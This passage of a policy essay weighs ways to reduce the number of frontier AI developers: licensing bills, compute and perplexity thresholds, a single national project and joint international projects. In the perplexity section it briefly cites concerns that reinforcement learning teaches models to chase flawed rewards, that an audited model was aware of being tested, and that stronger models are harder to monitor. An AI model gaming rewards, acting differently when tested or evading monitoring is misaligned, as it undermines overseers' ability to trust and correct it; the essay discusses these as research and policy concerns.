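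The bill has little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Some supporters of regulation also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported a new agency and was open to a temporary pause, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and hoped some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

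The proposals differ most in when a government could say no:

| Proposal | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate (Hawley's bill) | No permission needed, but developers must join the testing programme | Not restricted | Only for developers in the programme |
| Anthropic | No permission needed | Developers report on riskier models | Allowed unless the agency or a court blocks it |
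| *Certified Safe* | Permission needed | Permission needed | Permission needed |
| Sanders and Casar | Paused, then only with a charter | Banned for systems with a listed trait | Approval needed |

### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Suppose certifying a model costs $50 million, whatever the size of the developer. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every half-day. For a start-up with an annual budget of $200 million, certification would take a quarter of the budget.

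This could stop the start-up from trying. Suppose it needs two years' budget, $400 million, to build a competitive model, and has a 10% chance of earning $4.3 billion from it and a 90% chance of earning nothing. Its expected revenue is $430 million, which leaves an expected profit of $30 million. Certification turns this into an expected loss of $20 million. A larger company that expected to earn $4 billion from a similar model would go ahead either way.

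Delay makes this worse. If the agency took as long as the FDA takes to review a drug, the start-up would spend another $100–167 million while it waited, unless it could cut its costs. An established developer could live on income from its existing models during the wait.

Anderljung and colleagues saw this problem and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. Anthropic's framework avoids it by exempting them. The start-up in the example would be exempt even if its model used more than 10^25 FLOP, because it has little revenue and spends less than $1 billion a year. But a developer that copies the leaders' methods can get close to the frontier for a fraction of their spending, and its model could be about as dangerous as theirs. A broader exemption could therefore leave more critical attempts unregulated.

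### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's established companies shape regulation to their advantage. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking it by frightening the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The Washington Examiner column *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) makes the same accusation, arguing that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules.

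Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The thresholds support his claim, since almost no ten-person start-up would reach them. The column's argument about open models is stronger. Regulation is a greater threat to a developer that can't withdraw a model after release, and some companies that publish open weights are large enough for the rules to cover them.

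Kahn argues that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow many safety and labour rules. He accepts that regulation somewhat reduces their number and that chains probably find compliance easier. By contrast, Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, under the kind of certification that *Certified Safe* recommends.

Neither number measures how many companies licensing removed, because neither compares an industry before and after it was licensed. Most of the difference is probably due to the cost of entry, since a restaurant is cheap to open and an airliner costs billions to develop. Frontier AI is much closer to airliners. It had only three leading developers in 2026 without any licences, and a $50 million fee would hardly matter to a company that can pay for a $35 billion data centre. A licence would therefore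 probably have little effect on the number of leading developers, and more on the number of companies trying to catch up.

Capture could also happen after the law has passed. Howard warned that a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology might itself become the most powerful group in the world. Anderljung and colleagues worried that an agency without enough experts of its own would depend on the companies it regulated. They suggested rotating staff, consulting independent experts and requiring a cooling-off period before officials take jobs in the industry. These measures seem inadequate if the companies can outbid the agency for nearly every specialist.

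### Fewer developers, or safer ones?

None of these proposals limits the number of licences, and any reduction in the number of developers would be a side effect. Anderljung et al. and *Certified Safe* treat the burden on new entrants as a harm to reduce, and Amodei says he wants to help smaller competitors. Sanders and Casar want nobody to build superintelligence, not even a few chosen developers.

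A licence for each model limits the risk of each attempt, but not the total risk. Suppose an agency could measure the risk of catastrophe and approved any attempt below 2%. Five attempts just under the limit would carry a combined risk of nearly 10% if the risks were independent. To keep the total at 2%, the agency would have to hold each attempt to about 0.4%, or approve one and refuse the other four. An agency that judged each application on its own merits could not refuse the fifth on the grounds that it had already approved four. Legislators would have to let it take earlier approvals into account, which Anthropic's framework would not allow.

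## Compute thresholds and how many developers they cover over time

Before an agency can grant or refuse licences, legislators must decide which models need one. Most of the proposals use a compute threshold because developers can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Models with more training compute also tend to score higher on benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capabilities. The proxy has become less reliable in 2026. This affects consolidation because each developer that gets near the frontier without crossing the threshold adds an independent decision-maker that the licensing regime doesn't cover.

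### Estimating training compute

For a language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in four more when the training software works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

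6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.

Anyone who knows the hardware can check the figure. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that, 16,000 chips need about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million. Even SpaceXAI, which had the smallest stock of chips among the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, could perform 10^26 operations in under five days with that stock.

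The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. California's SB 53 also requires developers to count the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed.

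Outsiders rarely know a model's parameter count, its training tokens or the chips used, and their estimates of training compute can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. Nesov then halved his guess at the amount of hardware in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had also assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic and now thinks it was probably 16-bit. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so two developers who run the same chips for the same time at different precisions could report totals that differ fourfold. A regulator would need figures from the developers and a rule about which operations to count.

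### The thresholds of late 2026

Legislators and companies have mostly settled on 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP:

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
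| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion, a year | Proposal |
| *Certified Safe* | 10^26 | Agency may call in unusual designs slightly below | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar | 10^25 | None for the initial pause | Bill |

Some of these conditions apply to a model and others to the company behind it. According to the National Law Review, California's law covers a company as a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a single model above 10^26 FLOP. The company's smaller models still don't count as frontier models, however capable they are.

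### How many models cross the line

In May 2026, Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries. The true number is probably much higher, because the leading developers usually keep their training compute secret.

Even less is public about the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Grok 4 used about five times that much compute. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. Nesov infers that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it. All five leading American developers have enough chips to cross the threshold, but nobody outside the companies can say how many have.

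Forecasters expect the number of models above each compute threshold to rise steeply. A 2025 forecast used data on notable models released from 2017 to 2023 to model how later releases would be distributed across training compute, then counted those above each threshold. It estimated that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% intervals), with each year adding more than the year before. Epoch AI projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those two points would give about 45 in 2028, at the bottom of the first forecast's range.

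The number of developers will be much smaller than the number of models, since each developer trains several. Anthropic has released at least five since April. If every developer accounted for five of the models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, there would be between 9 and 30 developers.

Both forecasts assume that training runs keep growing as they did before. If other companies can also advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models will cross that threshold than the forecasters expected. This would weaken a regime that aims to control critical attempts, because its rules would cover fewer models even though the models would be just as capable.

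### Why a fixed line goes out of date

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford a training run above any fixed compute threshold. A law meant for three companies might later cover thirty. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many more models or raise their thresholds over time.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute, which Epoch AI calls an increase in software efficiency. A capability that once required a training run above the threshold can later be reached with a run below it. A regulator who wanted to keep covering that capability would have to lower the threshold.

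How fast this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| Tenfold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

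Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or fell slightly less than threefold each year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 17 months to almost four years.

The current rate is probably higher. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 have by themselves cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, as AI makes research more productive. His remarks appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of an article he published on 4 December. Neither figure is a measurement,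 and Kaplan's is a prediction, but the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP already exist.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions in SB 53, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The definitions are meant to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Orrick presents the yearly review as a safeguard against the law covering too many models as training runs grow. The department could recommend raising the threshold to address that worry, but a higher threshold would exclude more of the models that McCandlish described.

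McCandlish wants a compute threshold lower than 10^26, which he said had already left the Hugging Face hacking incident outside the rules. He repeated Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so he expects the lower threshold to newly cover more of its models than of most other developers'. That expectation makes the recommendation more credible, though disclosing Anthropic's belief in its efficiency was also good publicity for its engineers.

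### Lines that move with the frontier

A regulator could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses a similar moving definition for research, calling a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The 2025 forecast also projected that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no sharp rise.

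A steady number of models would suit an agency with a fixed staff, and small developers could stay exempt as the technology advanced. But the threshold would rise while the compute needed for any particular danger fell. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 10^26, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. In two years the threshold will be 2.5 × 10^27. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will then need only 1.1 × 10^25, about 225 times less than the threshold. If the threshold were fixed at 10^26, the capability would need nine times less than the threshold.

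This would be acceptable if society adapted to each level of capability before it became cheap. Better defences against hacking, for example, might make last year's hacking models harmless. But critical attempts don't become safer because another developer has trained a larger model. The threshold also depends on a single developer's behaviour. If one company carried out a wasteful training run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 FLOP and no longer cover rivals whose models were just as capable. And to find the largest run, the regulator would need reports from every developer that might have done it.

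### What training compute leaves out

Algorithmic progress is gradual, at least on average, so a regulator could in principle adjust a compute threshold for it once a year. Other changes in how developers build AI are harder to adjust for, because they raise capability with little extra compute or with compute used outside the training run.

Reinforcement learning is the most important complication for compute thresholds, because an operation spent on it may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Progress sped up in about April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. California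 counts compute for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so the total is complete if developers report it properly, but two models with equal totals can still differ widely in capability.

Compute spent when people use a model doesn't count as training. A reasoning model can solve harder problems by writing ten times as much before it answers, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. For the model with 400 billion parameters, each extra token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. A company with enough chips could thus get dangerous results from a model well below the threshold, though with few chips it could do so only slowly.

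In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If a company uses 10^27 FLOP to train a large model and then 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a smaller one on its outputs, the smaller model falls below a 10^26 threshold that counts only its own training compute. Foreign developers can do the same with American models they don't own. Adding the larger model's compute to the total would close part of this loophole, but much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, and it would be hard to decide how much training on it counts as distillation.

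### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for measuring what pretraining achieves, regardless of the compute used. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits based partly on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. At each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

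*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss normally falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data and compute. Each further improvement of the same size therefore takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused this acceleration, a compute threshold would register little of it, while a limit on perplexity would register all of it. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

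Pachocki also values perplexity because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties he acknowledged: perplexity is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to particular dangers, it ignores later training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

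Published losses are hard to compare across developers. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two models are about equally capable. Loss depends on the test text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, and OpenAI tested on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this by writing a shared test.

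Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, where the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
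|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that pretraining is already good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, a limit on perplexity might not prevent any critical attempts.

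Kaplan also objects that a developer could deliberately worsen its loss with almost no downside, for instance by changing how the learning rate declines near the end of training. Customers don't pay for low loss, and reinforcement learning could still bring the model to the same final ability. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or a real improvement. A general capability score is harder to manipulate, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

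Finally, Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Flaws in the reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which such flaws could occur. He cites an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which bad behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, and four models from one company can't show what a cap would do to the industry. He also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

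Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also doubt that perplexity alone is enough, but they would welcome a limit now if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because developers could improve the standard later. The objections to perplexity mostly apply to training compute too. A compute limit would also have treated a large model with little reinforcement learning as more dangerous than a smaller one with a lot.

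### Can a threshold keep the number small?

A compute threshold only determines which developers a rule covers. To reduce the number of independent deciders, the rule must either forbid something above the threshold or let an authority refuse permission, and developers below the threshold must be too weak to make a critical attempt.

That last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how much compute a critical attempt would take, and the amount falls every year. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have left Anthropic free to release most of its 2026 models. A ban on runs above 10^25 would cover more models, but a run of that size costs perhaps $14 million in chip rental, which thousands of companies could pay. If the law cut the threshold to a third of its level each year to keep up with better algorithms, a run at the threshold would cost about $1.6 million after two years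 by the same calculation. Regulators could still permit only one developer to exceed the threshold, but they would have to monitor far more organisations to make sure that nobody else did.

Limits on a company's total resources look more promising. Kaplan stresses that compute is still perhaps the most important input to AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed that final training runs are only a small part of the cost. A developer that wants to reach a new capability first therefore still needs billions of dollars, and a threshold like Anthropic's $1 billion in yearly research spending would identify it even if each run was small. Few companies spend that much, so the number covered would stay low for some time.

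But such a test covers pioneers and misses imitators, who can skip most of the experiments, so it would work only between the first developer's success and the first cheap copy. Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by only months, though most of them have far less money. After a year or two, a regulator therefore probably couldn't keep the list of covered developers short and still include everyone who could make a critical attempt.

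## A single national project

If thresholds cannot keep the number of developers small, a government could ban all frontier projects except one. Only that project's leaders would then decide on critical attempts in that country. Most writing on the idea concerns the United States, where the three leading developers are based.

### How to get from several developers to one

Hadshar and Davidson, in an analysis for Forethought, count both merging all the existing projects and closing all but the leader as centralising. Either would take heavy government involvement, though not necessarily government ownership. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how a favoured company could buy up its competitors if officials agreed not to enforce antitrust law against it. Officials could also hinder the competitors by restricting their access to chips, or ban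 unlicensed AGI projects and issue only one licence. Nationalisation would give officials the most direct control, but researchers who didn't want to work for the government might leave.

A government could also consolidate development through contracts. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president control the distribution of materials and services needed for national defence and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might use these powers, without changing who owns the companies, to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. She adds that this use of the Act is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

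A national project would need almost complete control of the chips. The five leading American developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A company that held back 16,000 of them, about 0.25%, could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six months, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Taking most of a company's chips would therefore stop it from pioneering, but not from copying the national project's work.

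### The "Manhattan Project" recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", which gives an order priority over others.

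The recommendation was an argument for speed and doesn't mention AI safety or having fewer developers. Contracts for several companies would help keep them all competing. The comparison to the Manhattan Project is also loose. As a reader pointed out in reply to Forethought, almost no Western group was working on an atomic bomb before the project, so it started an effort rather than consolidating one.

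### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, and considers only how to make such a project less dangerous. She wants its leaders to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and to plan early for what would follow success. She proposes seven safety features:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. They also have protected ways to dissent and an emergency channel. The model for the channel is an American intelligence system that cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
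2. Development halts when risk passes a defined threshold. Both leaders and technical staff can trigger an emergency pause, and each new stage requires an affirmative case that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects decisions such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
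5. A geopolitics division follows rival projects and prepares for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. A dedicated team develops ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, possibly through mechanisms in the chips.
7. The board limits how far AI systems may automate the project's research, and oversight increases as they speed it up.

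The choice of testing interval matters a good deal. Among the company policies she cites as precedents, OpenAI's required tests every time effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's every time it grew sixfold. Tenfold growth would therefore trigger three rounds of tests under OpenAI's policy and one under Google DeepMind's.

The pauses and the board would give the project a stopping rule. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the United States would start such a project mainly to reach AGI before its adversaries. Congress would then have to let a board of experts halt the project for safety, even though it had funded the project to move quickly. A board with only advisory powers would probably fail to persuade Congress to stop.

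### Racing at home and with China

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but they think the gain might be modest because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can slow separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the chips of the five American developers at the end of 2025 would have given one project about three and a half times as many as OpenAI had. If that lengthened the American lead, the project could slow down once its systems became dangerous and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. American leaders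 who had merged the industry to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause, however large their lead. On balance, Forethought guesses that the race would intensify.

One reader objected that a government might centralise AI development to make AI safe, which could alarm China less. The paper says this is much less likely than a project to beat China, and the 2024 recommendation supports that view.

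### One target or three

Theft can undo consolidation, because whoever steals a frontier model's weights can decide independently how to use or improve the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it would probably have the best protection the government could provide.

A reader of Forethought illustrated the advantage of a single project with invented numbers. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If three projects have similar models, the hackers must divide their effort, so suppose their chance against each falls to 33%. Their chance of succeeding at least once is then 1 − 0.67^3, or 70%. To be as secure as a single project, the three would each have to limit the hackers' chance to about 21%.

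The example assumes that the three thefts are independent and that any one of them would do as much harm as a theft from the single project. It also leaves out Hadshar and Davidson's main worry, that a national project would persuade China that AGI was worth stealing and bring on serious attacks earlier. If that raised the hackers' chance of robbing the single project above 70%, the three separate projects would be safer. A big national project might also employ more people who could leak. In Hadshar and Davidson's example, three companies with 100 staff each become one project with 1,000.

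One author thought the government could protect two to five projects well enough to stop most attacks by leading states, and perhaps their highest-priority operations. If so, governments could get most of the security benefit without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralising to protect models more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

### Slower, or just worse run?

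The researcher John Wentworth expected centralisation to slow progress greatly, and other commenters on Forethought's analysis debated whether this had happened in nuclear fusion research. On one account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of the tokamak, a large and expensive reactor design, won most of the government funding and work on alternatives declined. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics, whoever was in charge. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can test how fusion would have progressed if the funding had been spread more widely.

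Hadshar and Davidson had counted delay as a disadvantage, since it would shrink the lead over China. Someone worried about critical attempts could see it as a benefit, because it gives alignment research more time. The authors replied that they didn't favour bureaucracy that slowed everything and made people less competent, since safety work needs competence too.

Another commenter doubted that a single project would be well run. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and failed training runs, and a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a good one. The best of several companies will usually be better managed than a single project. If management quality were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a random project would score 50 on average, and the best of five would average 83. The best company matters most for ordinary products,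 but critical attempts may depend more on the worst of the five, which would average 17.

Arguments on the other side were that a monopoly could charge more for its models and pay its researchers less, leaving more to spend on development, and that it would be easier to stop. One commenter still opposed a project under Trump, expecting him to appoint someone who didn't understand or care about the dangers.

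### A tentative verdict against

Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising would be worse, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, including an easier coup. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and someone who puts it much higher might weigh these considerations differently. One of them became more worried about racing after some conversations, and later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

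They think the difference between a good and a bad central project matters more than the choice between one project and several. One of their designs would limit the central project's commercial power by confining it to pretraining and safety testing, while several companies fine-tuned its models and sold access to them. This design is now a weaker safeguard against critical attempts, because a company could use reinforcement learning to turn a model that had passed the central tests into a far more capable one. Each company would therefore still need permission for its later training.

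### Bostrom's case for companies under oversight

Bostrom's proposal, "open global investment", would leave development to companies and open them to investors from around the world, including rival states. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He favors this mainly because property law already exists and people largely trust it, whereas a new institution might take years to build. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals with shares in an American AGI company would also have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

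The American government already has a great deal of control over defence companies it doesn't own. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, restricts what they share with foreigners and places its own staff in their factories. In Bostrom's model, it could similarly block an AI product or halt development of more advanced systems until they met safety standards. If events moved too fast for ordinary regulation, officials could work inside the company. The government could therefore enforce a stopping rule without running the laboratories.

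He also argues that investment would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership. The comparison makes his model look more equal than it may be, because shares need not carry equal votes. He gives an example in which some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If 1% of shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

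The promises to investors also conflict with oversight. To deter seizure, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that could shut down American ones. For example, the computers might run only while at least four of nine countries kept sending approval, so any six could stop them by withholding it. Such a switch could serve as a stopping rule, but a home government would find it harder to stop a company with data centres abroad.

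Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If competition proved too dangerous, a government could combine his model with a forced merger or a single licence.

### Why rivals might sabotage a national project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a national project would invite attack. Rivals would have reason to stop any country racing towards superintelligence, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Expecting this, each country would hesitate to start. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and argues that it already exists.

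Rivals could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a project's data or training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its cooling systems and power stations with software, and finally with missiles. A buried data centre would have some protection from missiles, but it would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. To keep a crisis from becoming a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their responses predictable, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

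They also fear that a race would impair officials' judgement. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials afraid of losing to a rival might accept a risk of 10% or more.

If MAIM worked, the threat of attack by rivals would stop dangerous projects and so delay critical attempts without a treaty. But rivals would have to recognise a dangerous project in time, and a better training method, unlike a missile launch, might leave no sign outside the building. States could therefore strike too late, or attack a harmless project. Private data centres are just as exposed to attack as national projects. A national project is more provocative mainly because it makes the government's intentions public.

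### What the United States has set up

The American government had not established a centralised project by December 2026, and its policy has been to buy from several developers. In May it agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified military networks, according to The White House In Audio, a podcast. In June Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* reports that agencies had 120 days to make it easier to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors. The memorandum also directs them to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). This policy is close to Hadshar and Davidson's alternative of securing several projects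 without merging them.

A separate executive order that month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for work with the industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* also mentions an order on reviews of frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary.

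On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its announced work includes consulting consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Both leaders' agencies would matter if the government ever chose to centralise AI development. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence services that would help guard a national project, and the FTC enforces the antitrust laws that stand in the way of a merger.

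## Joint international projects

A government that merges its developers into one national project may alarm its rivals. Several governments could instead run a project together, which would spread the cost and leave fewer countries outside. But a joint project reduces the number of critical attempts only if its members also stop other developers from making them. If it opens alongside the existing companies, it adds another frontier developer. If five developers each make one critical attempt with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a sixth raises the combined risk from 41% to 47%.

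The main designs differ on this point and on who would control the project:

| Design | Members | Who decides | Chips and model weights | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Varies | Usually the member states | Shared computing centre | Allowed |
| Allied partnership | United States, allies and Western companies | American government, after consulting the others | In the United States | Not banned, but the newest chips may go only to the partnership |
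| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding countries, and others that buy in | Votes by shareholding, 52% American | Computing half in the United States; weights split among the founders | Needs approval above 10^27 FLOP |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | Not specified | One secure site | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Coordinated laboratories | Varies | Each laboratory directs its own research | Fewer than ten sites | Banned if the network replaces MAGIC's single site |
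| MIRI's draft agreement | Led by the United States and China, open to all | A council that begins with those two | Chips in monitored centres | Banned for everyone above 10^24 FLOP |

### CERN for AI

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Each member has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income.

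CERN's members share the cost of its accelerators, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a similar case for sharing the cost of the computing clusters that train frontier models. CERN's members also approved each new accelerator separately, so they never had to commit to the whole programme at once. An AI project funded this way would have a natural stopping point before each larger training run.

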